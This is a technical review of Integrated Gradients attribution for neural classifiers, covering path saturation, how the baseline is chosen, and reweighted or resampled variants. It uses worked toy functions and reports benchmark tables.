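The faithfulness test removed pixels from the highest score down and then from the lowest score up, and measured the area between the two output curves, with a larger area indicating more faithful scores. The stability test changed each pixel value by up to 0.05 at random, ten times per image, and recorded the largest change in the scores relative to their norm. Scores that changed less were more stable.

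| Average result, 90% cut | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut point α\* | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| Norm of Right IG ÷ norm of Left IG | 2.48 | 1.77 | 1.73 |
| Same ratio, using sums of absolute scores | 2.54 | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| Similarity of Left IG and Right IG | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| Similarity of Left IG and full IG | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Similarity of Right IG and full IG | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
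| Faithfulness: Left / Right / full | 0.284 / 0.157 / 0.249 | 0.171 / 0.088 / 0.146 | 0.142 / 0.081 / 0.128 |
| Change under perturbation: Left / Right / full | 0.53 / 0.67 / 0.57 | 0.77 / 0.91 / 0.81 | 0.60 / 0.90 / 0.71 |

On Inception-v3, the saturated stretch covers nearly three quarters of the line but accounts for only a tenth of the change in output. Yet the norm of its scores is about 2.5 times that of the scores from the rest of the line, and full IG resembles the saturated scores much more closely. A stricter cut, at 99%, weakens the effect. The ratio of norms stays above 1 for Inception-v3 (1.57) and ResNet-50 (1.05) but falls to 0.76 for VGG-19.

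Right IG has the larger norm partly because the saturated stretch is long. On Inception-v3, that stretch is about 2.6 times as long as the rest of the line, close to the ratio of the norms. But on VGG-19 the two parts are almost equally long, and Right IG's norm is still 1.7 times as large.

Left IG beats full IG by 11% to 17% on faithfulness and is slightly more stable. Right IG does worst on both tests but still scores more than half as high as Left IG on faithfulness. A ranking unrelated to the model would score about zero, so the saturated stretch carries information about what the classifier uses.

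Left IG, which stops the integral at α\*, gives exactly the scores that IG would give if the blend at α\* were the input. On Inception-v3, it therefore explains an image that is on average only 28% of the way from grey to the photograph. A small change in the input can also move the cut point a long way. If x₂ is 1.05 and x₃ is 0.95 in F, the total change in output becomes 1.3, the cut moves from 0.225 to about 0.57, and the Left IG score of x₂ jumps from 0.675 to about 1.8, while its full IG score only rises from 3 to 3.15.

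Miglani and colleagues advise users to plot the output and the size of the gradient along the line, and to compare IG with Split IG if the saturated stretch contributes a lot. They also call for tests on other architectures. In *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026), Myana, Jha and Wu averaged the output curves of 100 ImageNet images. The average curve was flat at first, changed rapidly, then levelled off, and the gradient spikes were noisier on the two flat parts.

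In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) kept or removed the top-ranked pixels and then retrained only the classifier's last layer. IG's ranking worked on ResNet-50, but on a Swin transformer it was almost indistinguishable from a random ranking. They suggest a long plateau as one possible cause, because IG did about as badly on Swin as gradient times input, which samples a single point on the plateau. This similarity is consistent with their explanation but doesn't show that a plateau caused the poor ranking.

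### Logits and probabilities

The Split IG results are for logits. If p is the softmax probability of the class, the gradient of p is the gradient of the class's logit multiplied by p(1 − p), plus terms from the other logits. This factor is at most 0.25 and shrinks towards zero as p approaches 1, so a stretch where the logit has large, cancelling gradients can have almost no gradient in p.

This fits what Sundararajan and colleagues saw in 2016 using probabilities. For a photograph of a reflex camera, where the final probability was 0.99, the average gradient was large at low α and nearly zero at high α. But if the probability levels off at 0.6, the factor is 0.24, close to its maximum, and the saturated stretch still influences the result. Miglani and colleagues conclude that explaining probabilities reduces the problem in some cases but does not solve it in general.

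### Gradients that point across the path

*Guided Integrated Gradients* found that the gradient's norm was an order of magnitude larger than the directional derivative. In its example image, the directional derivative was close to zero from α = 0.3 onwards, while the gradient stayed large. According to the paper, this happens because some images very close to any point on the line have much higher outputs and others have much lower ones, so the slope is steep in directions that the path doesn't take.

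When there are many features, the gradient's norm is normally much larger than the slope along the line, so the size of the gap alone doesn't show that anything has gone wrong. The slope per unit of distance is the gradient's norm times the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the line. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and in that many dimensions the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.003. A gradient with no relation to the line would then have a norm hundreds of times the slope.

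The result depends more on whether the part of the gradient perpendicular to the line averages out along it. On a flat stretch, completeness makes the contributions cancel across features, but any one pixel's contributions need not cancel from one point on the line to the next. If the gradients at 200 points were unrelated, their average would be about 14 times smaller than a single gradient, and most of the unwanted scores would fade.

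The Guided IG paper checked this on a photograph of a house finch by comparing the gradients at α = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 with those at every other step. The gradients tended to point in similar directions, so a pixel's contributions accumulate. In F, the gradient is the same everywhere on the flat stretch, so nothing averages out.

The part of the line near the baseline can also cause problems. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) reports that in language models the gradients are large near the baseline, where the inputs are unlike any real text, and that this region dominates the integral. Cutting off the part of the path near the actual input would not help in this case.

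### Are the cancelling scores noise?

The Guided IG paper calls attributions from saturated stretches noise, on the grounds that they fall on pixels that don't contribute to the output. Yang, Wang and Bilgic (2023) make the most explicit case for the word in *IDGI*. They split each step of the path into a part along the gradient and a part perpendicular to it. They argue that attributions from the perpendicular part explain nothing because that part leaves the output unchanged, and they call it the "noise direction". Walker and colleagues turn a similar idea into an axiom that the path should add nothing to any score wherever the directional derivative is zero.

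F is a counterexample to both arguments. On its flat stretch, every step lies entirely in the noise direction, yet F still depends on x₂ and x₃. Resetting x₂ to 0 at the input lowers the output from 1 to −2, and resetting x₃ raises it to 4. The scores of 3 for x₂ and −3 for x₃ are therefore exactly right, and a method that follows the proposed axiom would discard three quarters of each. The output can be flat because the features have no effect or because two large effects cancel, and the output curve alone doesn't show which.

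The same ambiguity affects a common way of checking for noise. In the reflex-camera photograph, the gradient at the input highlighted regions to the left of and above the camera. Sundararajan and colleagues blacked out parts of those regions, saw the probability rise slightly from 0.9938 to 0.9966, and concluded that the regions were irrelevant. But resetting x₂ and x₃ together in F also leaves the output unchanged. A more informative check would reset the pixels with positive scores separately from those with negative scores.

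Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, objected that researchers were designing methods around saturation without having tested whether it causes noisy gradient maps. They trained a classifier on small images whose top-left corner they had filled with random values. The corner was useless for the task, but the gradient there was not zero, which they took as evidence that gradient maps can be untruthful. However, a non-zero gradient means that the output does respond to the corner, and a model can respond to a feature that is irrelevant to its task. Their own explanation is that networks fail to filter out irrelevant features. If so, the map may accurately reflect how the network responds to them.

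There is also good evidence that real classifiers differ from F in more than size. In F, Left IG ranks x₁ above x₂ and does worse than full IG on the faithfulness test. On all three of Miglani and colleagues' classifiers, Left IG does better than full IG, which is hard to explain if the scores it drops are as accurate as those in F.

The stability of IG scores supports the same conclusion. Changing each feature of F by up to 0.05 changes its IG scores by less than 5% of their norm, but perturbations of that size changed the classifiers' IG scores by 57% to 81%. Myana and colleagues tested six ImageNet networks, including recent transformers, and found that the relative change in IG scores was 19 to 134 times the relative change in the image for the worst of 50 perturbations. For small perturbations of F's input, that ratio can't exceed about 1.2.

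Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, offer a plausible reason. They plotted a pixel's partial derivatives along a line so short that the images at its two ends looked identical, and the derivatives still fluctuated sharply. Saturated scores in real networks probably combine genuine effects that cancel each other out with local fluctuations like these. Nobody has a reliable way to separate the two, and *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still calls it uncertain whether such noise reflects features the model learned or the limits of the method.

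### Which of these problems a new path can cure

F is a sum of one-feature functions, so no path can remove the 3 and the −3. Only a different baseline would change them. A path can help only where features interact. Two variants of F have exactly the same output curve on the straight line but behave differently elsewhere:

G = min(1, 4x₁) + 3x₁(x₂ − x₃)

H = min(1, 4x₁) + 12x₁(1 − x₁)(x₂ − x₃)

| Function | IG | x₁ moves first | x₁ moves last | Change in output if x₂ is reset to 0 at the input |
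|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | (1, 3, −3) | (1, 3, −3) | (1, 3, −3) | −3 |
| G | (1, 1.5, −1.5) | (1, 3, −3) | (1, 0, 0) | −3 |
| H | (1, 2, −2) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 0 |

H is the case that designers of new paths hope for. At the baseline and at the input, x₂ and x₃ have no effect on the output. They matter only for blends in which x₁ is partway between its baseline and input values, and IG gives them large scores because the straight line passes through those blends. A path that moves x₁ separately removes these scores without losing any accurate information.

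For G, the choice of path can reduce the scores of x₂ and x₃ to zero or double them. The cleanest result, (1, 0, 0), gives x₂ a score of zero even though resetting x₂ lowers the output by 3. So if a new path produces a tidier image, the features must interact, but the scores that disappeared may still have reflected real effects on the output.

When a feature's gradient is zero along the straight line, the interaction between features also determines whether another path can give it credit. Zhuo and Ge use max(x₁, x₂ − 1) with input (3, 3). From a baseline of (0, 0), x₁ is the larger term along the whole straight line, so IG gives (3, 0). Changing x₂ before x₁ gives (1, 2), which credits both features. In contrast, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) is zero whenever both inputs are between −1 and 0.5, so no monotone path from (−1, −1) to (0.5, 0.5) can give either feature a nonzero score.

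Cai and colleagues suggest that interaction between features may be a second reason IG fails on the Swin transformer. Their example is the function (x₁ − x₂)², with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). Both partial derivatives are zero along the straight line, so IG gives (0, 0) even though both features influence the function. Cai and colleagues propose averaging over several paths that leave the line. Moving x₁ first gives (1, −1) and moving x₂ first gives (−1, 1), but the average of the two is again (0, 0). Any method that treats the two features alike must give (0, 0), because their scores have to be equal and sum to zero. A single asymmetric path gives non-zero scores, but which feature moves first determines their signs.

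## Choosing the baseline

In the function F = min(1, 4x₁) + 3x₂ − 3x₃ from the previous section, every path from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1) gives x₂ a score of 3 and x₃ a score of −3. If the baseline is (0, 1, 1) instead, IG gives (1, 0, 0). Both sets of scores are correct for the same model and input. Choosing the second baseline means taking 1 as the normal value of x₂ and x₃, and since the input has those values, both features score 0.

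### What the baseline determines

By completeness, the scores sum to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline, so changing the baseline usually changes the total. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, describe a climate example from a 2023 study by Mamalakis and colleagues. A network estimated the average global temperature from a map of one year's temperatures. With a zero baseline, the scores explained why the network predicted 15.4°C rather than 0°C, and they covered much of the tropics and subtropics. With the average map for 1850–1880 as the baseline, the scores explained why 2022 was warmer than the pre-industrial period, and they highlighted land and mid-latitude oceans. With a map for 2025, the scores were small because they explained a difference of only 0.3°C.

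The baseline also determines where the straight line runs and how much of it is saturated. Moving the baseline from (0, 0, 0) to (0.2, 0, 0) makes F reach its final value a sixteenth of the way along the line instead of a quarter, and changes the scores from (1, 3, −3) to (0.2, 3, −3).

Changing one feature's baseline value can change the attributions of other features, because it moves the integration path. For the function H = min(1, 4x₁) + 12x₁(1 − x₁)(x₂ − x₃) at the input (1, 1, 1), IG gives (1, 2, −2) from the baseline (0, 0, 0) but (0, 0, 0) from the baseline (1, 0, 0). In both cases x₂ and x₃ go from 0 to 1, but from (1, 0, 0) x₁ stays at 1 along the whole path, where x₂ and x₃ have no effect on the output.

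Completeness holds for every baseline, so it can't be used to choose one. The usual check is that the output at the baseline is close to zero. *WOMBAT* (2026), a benchmark for attribution methods on molecules, sets all features to zero on the grounds that all its networks detect no pattern there. Sundararajan and colleagues also want the baseline to contain no signal at all, which is harder to check. They point out that a black image and an image of random noise both contain no objects, and they prefer black partly because it can make edges show more cleanly in the attributions. For text they use an all-zero embedding, which isn't a valid input, but they argue that it works because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings.

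### Features at their baseline value

If a feature has the same value in the baseline and the input, it stays constant along any monotone path, so its attribution is zero however strongly the model depends on it.

For example, a darkness detector with a single pixel could compute D(x) = 1 − x, where 0 is black and 1 is white. A black pixel produces the highest possible output, 1. With a black baseline, the pixel's score is (0 − 0) × (−1) = 0. With a white baseline, it is (0 − 1) × (−1) = 1. The average score is 0.5, which equals the output for the black pixel (1) minus the average output at the two baselines (0.5).

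| Baseline | Score of a black pixel (x = 0) | Score of a grey pixel (x = 0.5) | Score of a white pixel (x = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| White | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Average of the two | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

Averaging gives the black pixel a nonzero score, but the grey pixel now scores zero. Because D is linear, the average equals the score that a single grey baseline would give. In a nonlinear network, a grey pixel's two scores need not cancel, so averaging can leave no pixel value that always scores zero.

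Lundstrom and colleagues give the example of a model that recognises a blackbird by its black feathers, whose importance a black baseline would hide. They mention a TensorFlow tutorial that averages the results for black and white baselines. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, *Distill*, 2020) shows the same problem with the black parts of a killer whale. It also describes a medical model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient's blood sugar were zero, their life would be in danger, but a baseline of zero would give blood sugar no credit for the model's prediction.

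A feature that counts as missing should get no credit, and Sturmfels and colleagues call this central to the definition of a baseline. This is a problem when the value that represents "missing" also carries information, as black does in an image of a blackbird.

### Constant, blurred and random baselines

A zero baseline is the simplest to produce, but its meaning depends on how the data were prepared. If the developer has subtracted each feature's mean, zero represents the mean, and an all-zero image looks grey. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025), which explains classifiers of pathology slides, warns that a zero vector in embedding space may have an unintended meaning.

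A mean baseline sets each feature to its average value, or each colour channel to its average over the image or dataset. Any feature already at its average then gets an attribution of zero. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* adds that the mean of a dataset often favours the most common class, so it isn't neutral between classes.

A blurred baseline is a smoothed copy of the input that keeps the broad layout but loses detail. Smooth regions get small scores, even if the model relies on them. In a clear sky, for example, each pixel already resembles its neighbours, so blurring hardly changes it. Edges and fine textures change more and can score higher. The user also has to choose the width of the blur.

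With a random-noise baseline, attributions don't consistently miss pixels of one particular colour. A uniform baseline draws each pixel value uniformly at random from the valid range. Some pixels get baseline values close to their input values and so receive almost no attribution, which leaves specks in the attribution map. Averaging the attributions over several draws reduces the specks.

A noise baseline can also keep some properties of real data. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) uses two baselines for recordings of brain activity: zero, which represents no signal, and Gaussian noise, which has the mean and variance of the training data but none of its patterns over time.

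Sturmfels and colleagues also test Gaussian noise centred on the input. Averaging over many such baselines can hide important features. In a linear model, a feature's positive and negative scores cancel because it is as likely to start above its final value as below it. Its average score is then zero, apart from the effect of keeping pixels within the valid range, even if the model depends on it heavily.

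The maximum-distance baseline sets each pixel to whichever end of the valid range is further from its original value. Every pixel then differs from its baseline by at least half the range, so none is in the blind spot. But Sturmfels and colleagues point out that this baseline contains a lot of information about the original image, since it resembles a high-contrast negative. It can also give similar pixels very different scores. In the darkness detector, a pixel of 0.49 gets a baseline of 1 and a score of 0.51, while a pixel of 0.51 gets a baseline of 0 and a score of −0.51.

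To compare baselines, Sturmfels and colleagues computed attributions for 1,000 correctly classified images with the classifier Inception V4. They replaced the highest-scoring pixels with either a mean value or a blurred version and recorded how fast the logit fell. Uniform noise and training images did better than most other baselines. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test also removed pixels by blurring them. Part of a baseline's success may therefore come from its similarity to the way the test removes pixels, and the researchers don't name a best baseline.

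Changing the baseline can matter more than changing the path. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tested three baselines on 500 ImageNet images with the ResNet-18 classifier. Its measure, DiffID, is the insertion score minus the deletion score, so higher is better.

| Method | Zero baseline | Mean baseline | Blurred baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
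| Spectral IG, which uses a different path | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

The new path leads IG by 0.189 with a zero baseline but by only 0.010 with a blurred one. Anyone who compared them using only the zero baseline would have credited the new path with an advantage that IG can mostly match by changing its baseline.

### Averaging over training examples

Expected Gradients replaces the single baseline with the training data. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, define the score of feature i as

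EGᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ].

Here E is the average over baselines x′ drawn at random from the training data and positions α drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The result equals the average of the IG scores computed with each training example as the baseline. These averaged scores sum to the model's output at the input minus its average output over the training data.

Computing IG for 100 baselines with 50 steps each would take 5,000 gradients. Expected Gradients draws a new baseline and a new position on the path each time, so each draw requires only one gradient and the user can stop after any number of draws. This random sampling introduces error. Sturmfels and colleagues used 500 draws and found that the sum of the scores approached its correct value more slowly than with IG.

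Erion and colleagues wanted a method fast enough to use while training a network, so that they could penalise undesirable attributions. A single draw per example at each training step was enough, because the errors average out over many steps. Explaining a single prediction after training takes many draws, because there are no training steps over which the errors can average out.

Expected Gradients outperformed IG in 17 of 18 tests on synthetic data with correlated features, mostly by about 2% and never by more than 7%. The reported p-value of 0.00007 assumes that the 18 tests are independent. But the tests are variations on keeping or removing features in the same data, so the p-value overstates the evidence.

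Averaging over baselines still requires deciding what "missing" means. In a linear model, Expected Gradients gives the same scores as IG with the mean of the training data as its baseline, so a feature at its average value scores zero. For images, a blend of the input with a training photograph looks like a double exposure, unlike anything the classifier was trained on. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) reports that Expected Gradients often overrates irrelevant background, possibly because backgrounds differ between photographs, so the values of background pixels change a lot along the path.

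Baselines from the same class as the input cause another problem. Suppose a classifier with two equally common classes always gives probabilities of 0 or 1. For an input with probability 1, half of the training examples also have probability 1, and using any of them as the baseline gives scores that sum to zero. The average total across all training examples used as baselines is therefore 0.5.

Restricting the set of baselines can help. According to *FRInGe* (2026), a particle physics study obtained more meaningful attributions by averaging over background events, which lack the signal of interest, than by using a zero baseline. *FRInGe* defines the reference as a set of predicted probabilities, which avoids choosing an input by hand.

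### Weighting baselines by suitability

Weighted Integrated Gradients gives more weight to baselines that seem to produce better explanations. In *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients*, Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) use six baselines for each image: black, white, the median colour, the average colour of the four corners, and two images of uniform noise.

The method computes IG for each baseline, then masks pixels in order of their scores and counts how many it must mask to halve the model's output. Each baseline's weight is inversely proportional to this count. If the counts for two baselines are 1,000 and 3,000 pixels, their weights are 3/4 and 1/4. The final scores are the weighted average of the IG scores.

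A binary search finds the number of pixels quickly if the output keeps falling as the mask grows, which isn't guaranteed. The published pseudocode runs the search backwards, masking more pixels when the output is already too low.

Across seven image classifiers, the weights lowered the average deletion score from 0.0575 to 0.0428, where lower is better. The average overlap with the marked object rose from 0.407 to 0.455. The method took 3.45 seconds per image, compared with 0.60 seconds for equal weights.

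The deletion result is partly circular, because the method chooses its weights with one masking test and the evaluation uses another. The overlap result is more independent, although it has the usual weakness of localisation scores. Tran and colleagues call their comparison method Expected Gradients, but in these experiments it weights the same six artificial baselines equally. The results therefore don't show that weighting beats an average over training images.

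The weights also depend on the model, so the method loses linearity, as methods with an adaptive path do. A modified form of completeness still holds, in which the weighted average of the baseline outputs replaces the single baseline output.

### Counterfactual baselines

A counterfactual baseline is a version of the input that belongs to another class, such as a photograph of a horse altered to show a zebra. The scores then explain why the model predicted one class rather than the other. *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals* (2021) uses such an image as the baseline for IG. *GANMEX* (2020) generates one with a generative network, because the training set may not contain a suitable example. Sampling real examples from the other class takes less computation. For slides that contain tumours, *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* samples patches of tissue from slides without tumours.

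The blind spot is useful when the baseline is a counterfactual. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) considers an ideal counterfactual for medical data, which differs from the patient's data only in the features that show disease. The paper proves that, with this baseline, IG gives non-zero scores only to those features. All the other features have the same value in the input and the baseline, so their scores are zero.

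An ideal counterfactual can explain what a tumour contributed to a model's output, but it can't show whether the model uses the right evidence. Suppose x₁ indicates a tumour, x₂ indicates a mark that one hospital's scanner leaves on its images, and the model computes x₁ + 5x₂. For the input (1, 1), the ideal counterfactual is (0, 1), which removes only the tumour, and IG gives (1, 0). These scores suggest that the model uses only the tumour, although it relies far more on the mark. A baseline of (0, 0) would give (1, 5).

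In practice, counterfactuals only approximate the ideal baseline. The same 2025 paper proves that, under certain assumptions, moving the baseline closer to the ideal one lowers an upper limit on the error in the scores. The actual error can still rise, because a small change in the baseline can make IG scores jump. For min(x₁, x₂) with input (3, 3), moving the baseline from (0, 0.1) to (0.1, 0) changes the scores from (3, 0) to (0, 3).

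An adversarial example, which is an input with tiny changes designed to fool a model, could also be a misleading baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues warn that someone could imperceptibly alter a picture of a microscope so that the model gives "elephant" a score of zero. The altered picture would meet the condition of a near-zero output, but the attributions could reflect how the baseline was made. They therefore also ask that the baseline contain no signal at all.

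Choosing a baseline close to the input can go badly wrong, as a linear model shows. If f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ and we build the baseline by moving each feature of the input a small distance ε in the direction that lowers the output, the score of feature i is ε|wᵢ|. Every score is positive or zero, and none depends on the input, so two different images would get identical attributions. The total score, which equals the change in output, can still be large. With 150,528 pixel values, weights of size 0.01 and ε = 0.01, it is about 15.

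Counterfactual baselines contain signal by design, so they can't meet Sundararajan and colleagues' requirement that a baseline contain none. They may also differ from the input by an adversarial change instead of a meaningful one, especially when an algorithm searches for any small change that alters the model's output. IG² uses the model's gradients to build its counterfactual baseline, GradCF, so GradCF needs to be checked for adversarial changes. These changes are less likely when the baseline is a real example or comes from a well-trained generator, but such baselines can differ from the input in unrelated ways, such as a new background, and those differences also receive scores. Users should look at the difference between the input and the baseline before they interpret the attribution.

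### When the average never occurs

In a physical system, even an ordinary average can be an impossible state. Higgs and colleagues studied this with Lorenz-63, a simple model of convection that is a standard example of chaos. Three numbers describe its state, and they change according to

dX/dt = 10(Y − X), dY/dt = X(28 − Z) − Y, dZ/dt = XY − (8/3)Z.

The system traces a shape with two lobes. Higgs and colleagues trained a small network to forecast its state 0.25 time units ahead and used the mean state as the IG baseline. They caution that a system may never reach its mean state, which is common when there are many variables, and that this baseline may then be a problem for a model trained on realistic states.

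A Lorenz-63 system that keeps moving between its two lobes never passes exactly through its long-run mean. Changing the signs of X and Y leaves the equations unchanged, and the two lobes mirror each other, so X and Y both average zero. But if X and Y are ever both zero, their rates of change are zero too, so they stay at zero while Z shrinks towards zero, and the chaotic motion stops. Higgs and colleagues note that an all-zero baseline also lies outside the region the system visits.

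They also checked the network's attributions against references computed from the equations. For IG, the reference applies the same formula to the exact derivatives of the system. For all but one of the attribution methods they compared, the sizes of the scores correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the reference built in the same way. With references built in a different way, the correlations were only 0.19 to 0.33. High agreement shows that the network has learned derivatives close to the true ones along the path. It can't show that the mean is a good baseline, because the reference also uses the mean as its baseline.

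For weather and climate models, Higgs and colleagues suggest baselines that match the question, such as the average conditions for the time of year, a reference forecast, or another forecast from the same ensemble. Even a line between two realistic states may pass through unrealistic ones. It is still unknown how much this distorts attributions in full-scale models of the Earth.

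## Keeping the straight line but weighting or sampling it unevenly

One can keep the baseline and the straight path but change how much each gradient counts. If the noise comes from the saturated part of the path, giving the gradients there less weight should reduce it. This adds little computation, because IG computes the gradients anyway.

A short step dα along the line adds (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) vᵢ dα to the IG score of feature i, where vᵢ is the partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ at that point. Over all features, these amounts sum to g′(α) dα, the change in output over the step. Some methods multiply the amounts by a weight that varies along the line. Others keep each step's change in output but divide it differently among the features. The table applies both approaches to F = min(1, 4x₁) + 3x₂ − 3x₃ with baseline (0, 0, 0) and input (1, 1, 1). The output rises from 0 to 1 over the first quarter of the line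 and then stays flat.

| Method | What a short step adds to the score of feature i | Scores for F |
|---|---|---|
| IG | (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) vᵢ dα | (1, 3, −3) |
| Integrated Decision Gradients | (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) vᵢ dα × g′(α) | (4, 3, −3) |
| Path-Sampled IG, uniform starts | (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) vᵢ dα × α | (0.125, 1.5, −1.5) |
| IDGI | g′(α) dα × vᵢ² / Σⱼ vⱼ² | (0.47, 0.26, 0.26) |
| Entropy-Regularized IG, temperature 3 | g′(α) dα × exp(vᵢ²/3) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ²/3) | (0.84, 0.08, 0.08) |

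Sampling the line unevenly changes the accuracy of the sum but not the quantity it approximates, as long as each sample counts in proportion to the length of line it represents.

### Weighting by the slope of the output

Integrated Decision Gradients, introduced by Walker and colleagues in 2023, multiplies each gradient by the directional derivative g′(α), so gradients count most where the output changes fastest and not at all where it is flat. For F, the scores have the same proportions as those of Left IG, which stops the integral once the output has nearly levelled off. Unlike Left IG, Integrated Decision Gradients doesn't need a cut-off point.

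The weight also changes the sum of the scores, which is now ∫ g′(α)² dα instead of the ∫ g′(α) dα that completeness requires. For the one-variable function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) with baseline 0 and input 2, g′(α) is 2 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. The score is therefore 2² × ½ = 2, but the output changes by only 1. If the input is 4 instead, the score rises to 4, although the output is the same. A longer saturated stretch therefore raises the score even though the gradients there are zero.

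The scores also violate linearity. Doubling f doubles both the gradient and the weight, so the scores quadruple. Replacing f with −f changes the sign of both, so the scores stay the same. If the output decreases on the way from the baseline to the input, a feature that lowers it can get a positive score, so the signs are reliable only where the output is rising.

Walker and colleagues nevertheless claim that their method keeps the axioms of IG. In their proof, they change the variable of integration from α to the output, arrive at an integral of vᵢ over the change in output, and call this a path integral. But a path integral multiplies vᵢ by the distance that feature i moves. The proof also assumes that the output never falls, but the one-variable example meets that assumption and still contradicts the claim. The method does still give zero to features the model ignores and the same scores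 to networks that compute the same function.

According to a second theorem, this is the only path method that satisfies the new axiom, under which a point on the line contributes exactly when the directional derivative there is non-zero. The proof shows that the method satisfies the axiom, but not that it is the only one that does. Weighting by the absolute value of g′(α) would also satisfy the axiom, and would keep the sign of each gradient.

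### Placing samples where the output changes

Fifty evenly spaced samples can miss most of a short, steep rise in the network's output. Walker and colleagues first run the network at N evenly spaced points and record how much the output changes over each interval. They then distribute M gradient samples in proportion to these changes, so an interval with 20% of the total change gets 20% of the samples, rounded to a whole number. They recommend setting N equal to M. In one of their examples, 31 of 50 samples land in the first fifth of the line, where the logit rises from 0 to 7.2. Judging by eye, they found 50 samples placed this way as good as 600 evenly spaced ones.

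Intervals whose share rounds to zero get no samples. This does little harm when their weight is close to zero, but it would distort plain IG. With four intervals, every sample for F would fall in the first quarter, and IG would give (1, 0.75, −0.75) instead of (1, 3, −3). The published pseudocode also skips intervals where the output changes in the opposite direction to its overall change, because their computed number of samples is negative.

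The main experiment used 5,000 ImageNet images, a black baseline and three convolutional networks. Integrated Decision Gradients scored best in all twelve combinations of network and test. The table shows insertion scores (higher is better) and deletion scores (lower is better). "Best adaptive path" is the better of Guided IG and Adversarial Gradient Integration, two methods whose paths are not straight.

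| Test and network | IG | Left IG | Best adaptive path | Integrated Decision Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion, ResNet-101 | 0.498 | 0.535 | 0.561 | 0.592 |
| Insertion, ResNet-152 | 0.517 | 0.562 | 0.577 | 0.615 |
| Insertion, ResNeXt | 0.276 | 0.299 | 0.307 | 0.324 |
| Deletion, ResNet-101 | 0.181 | 0.148 | 0.155 | 0.108 |
| Deletion, ResNet-152 | 0.202 | 0.148 | 0.164 | 0.118 |
| Deletion, ResNeXt | 0.101 | 0.078 | 0.082 | 0.068 |

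Cutting the line short did better on deletion than either adaptive path. The method's wrong totals cannot lower its score on any of these tests, and the tests provide little evidence about newer architectures. The November 2026 comparison by Myana and colleagues includes transformers but omits this method.

A separate ablation on ResNet-101 tried the weight and the adaptive sampling one at a time.

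| Insertion / deletion | Even sampling | Adaptive sampling |
|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.513 / 0.167 | 0.532 / 0.146 |
| Integrated Decision Gradients | 0.546 / 0.135 | 0.586 / 0.110 |

Walker and colleagues conclude that the weight solves the saturation problem and that the sampling only assists it. Their results don't clearly support this, since the weight alone raises the insertion score by 0.033 and adaptive sampling then adds another 0.040. Part of that second gain is probably due to the weight, because 50 evenly spaced samples approximate the weighted integral badly. IG's gain from adaptive sampling is just as hard to interpret, because if the sampling skipped flat intervals there too, it produced a truncated IG rather than a more accurate one.

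### Starting from a random point on the line

A weight can also depend only on the position α along the line. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues, 2026) uses the name Path-Weighted IG for any method that multiplies the gradient at α by a fixed function of α. The paper's new method, Path-Sampled IG, keeps the input fixed and draws the baseline at random from the straight line.

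If the baseline sits at position s, IG covers only the rest of the line, and the score of feature i is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫ₛ¹ vᵢ dα.

If the path starts at a random position s, the gradient at position α counts only when s is at most α. Averaged over random starts, its weight is therefore G(α), the cumulative distribution function of s. With uniform starts, G(α) = α, so the gradient at 0.9 counts nine times as much as the gradient at 0.1. A single weighted sum gives the same average, so the random draws are unnecessary.

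A cumulative distribution never decreases, so Path-Sampled IG always gives more weight to the end of the line near the input, which Left IG discards. For F, the share of x₁ in the sum of absolute scores falls from 1/7 under IG to 1/25 under Path-Sampled IG. To give the saturated part less weight, one would have to sample the end point instead of the start, which gives a weight of 1 − α. Path-Sampled IG suits cases where gradients near the baseline dominate, which *Jacobian Scopes* reports for language models.

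Linearity still holds because the weight doesn't depend on the model. Each gradient keeps its sign, but if a feature's gradient changes sign along the line, its weighted score can have a different sign from its IG score. Completeness holds only in a modified form, in which the scores sum to the output at the input minus the average output at the starting points. In the one-variable example, the output averages 0.75 along the line, so the score is 0.25 instead of 1.

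Kamalov and colleagues state that the error shrinks as 1/√m with m random starts, but as 1/m when m even steps approximate the weighted integral. The first rate is standard. They give the second for continuously differentiable models, which is slightly too broad, because a continuous gradient alone doesn't guarantee any particular rate. The 1/m rate holds if the gradient's rises and falls along the line add up to a finite total, a condition that ReLU networks also meet. But ordinary IG with m even steps already has the 1/m rate, so the improvement is only over random sampling.

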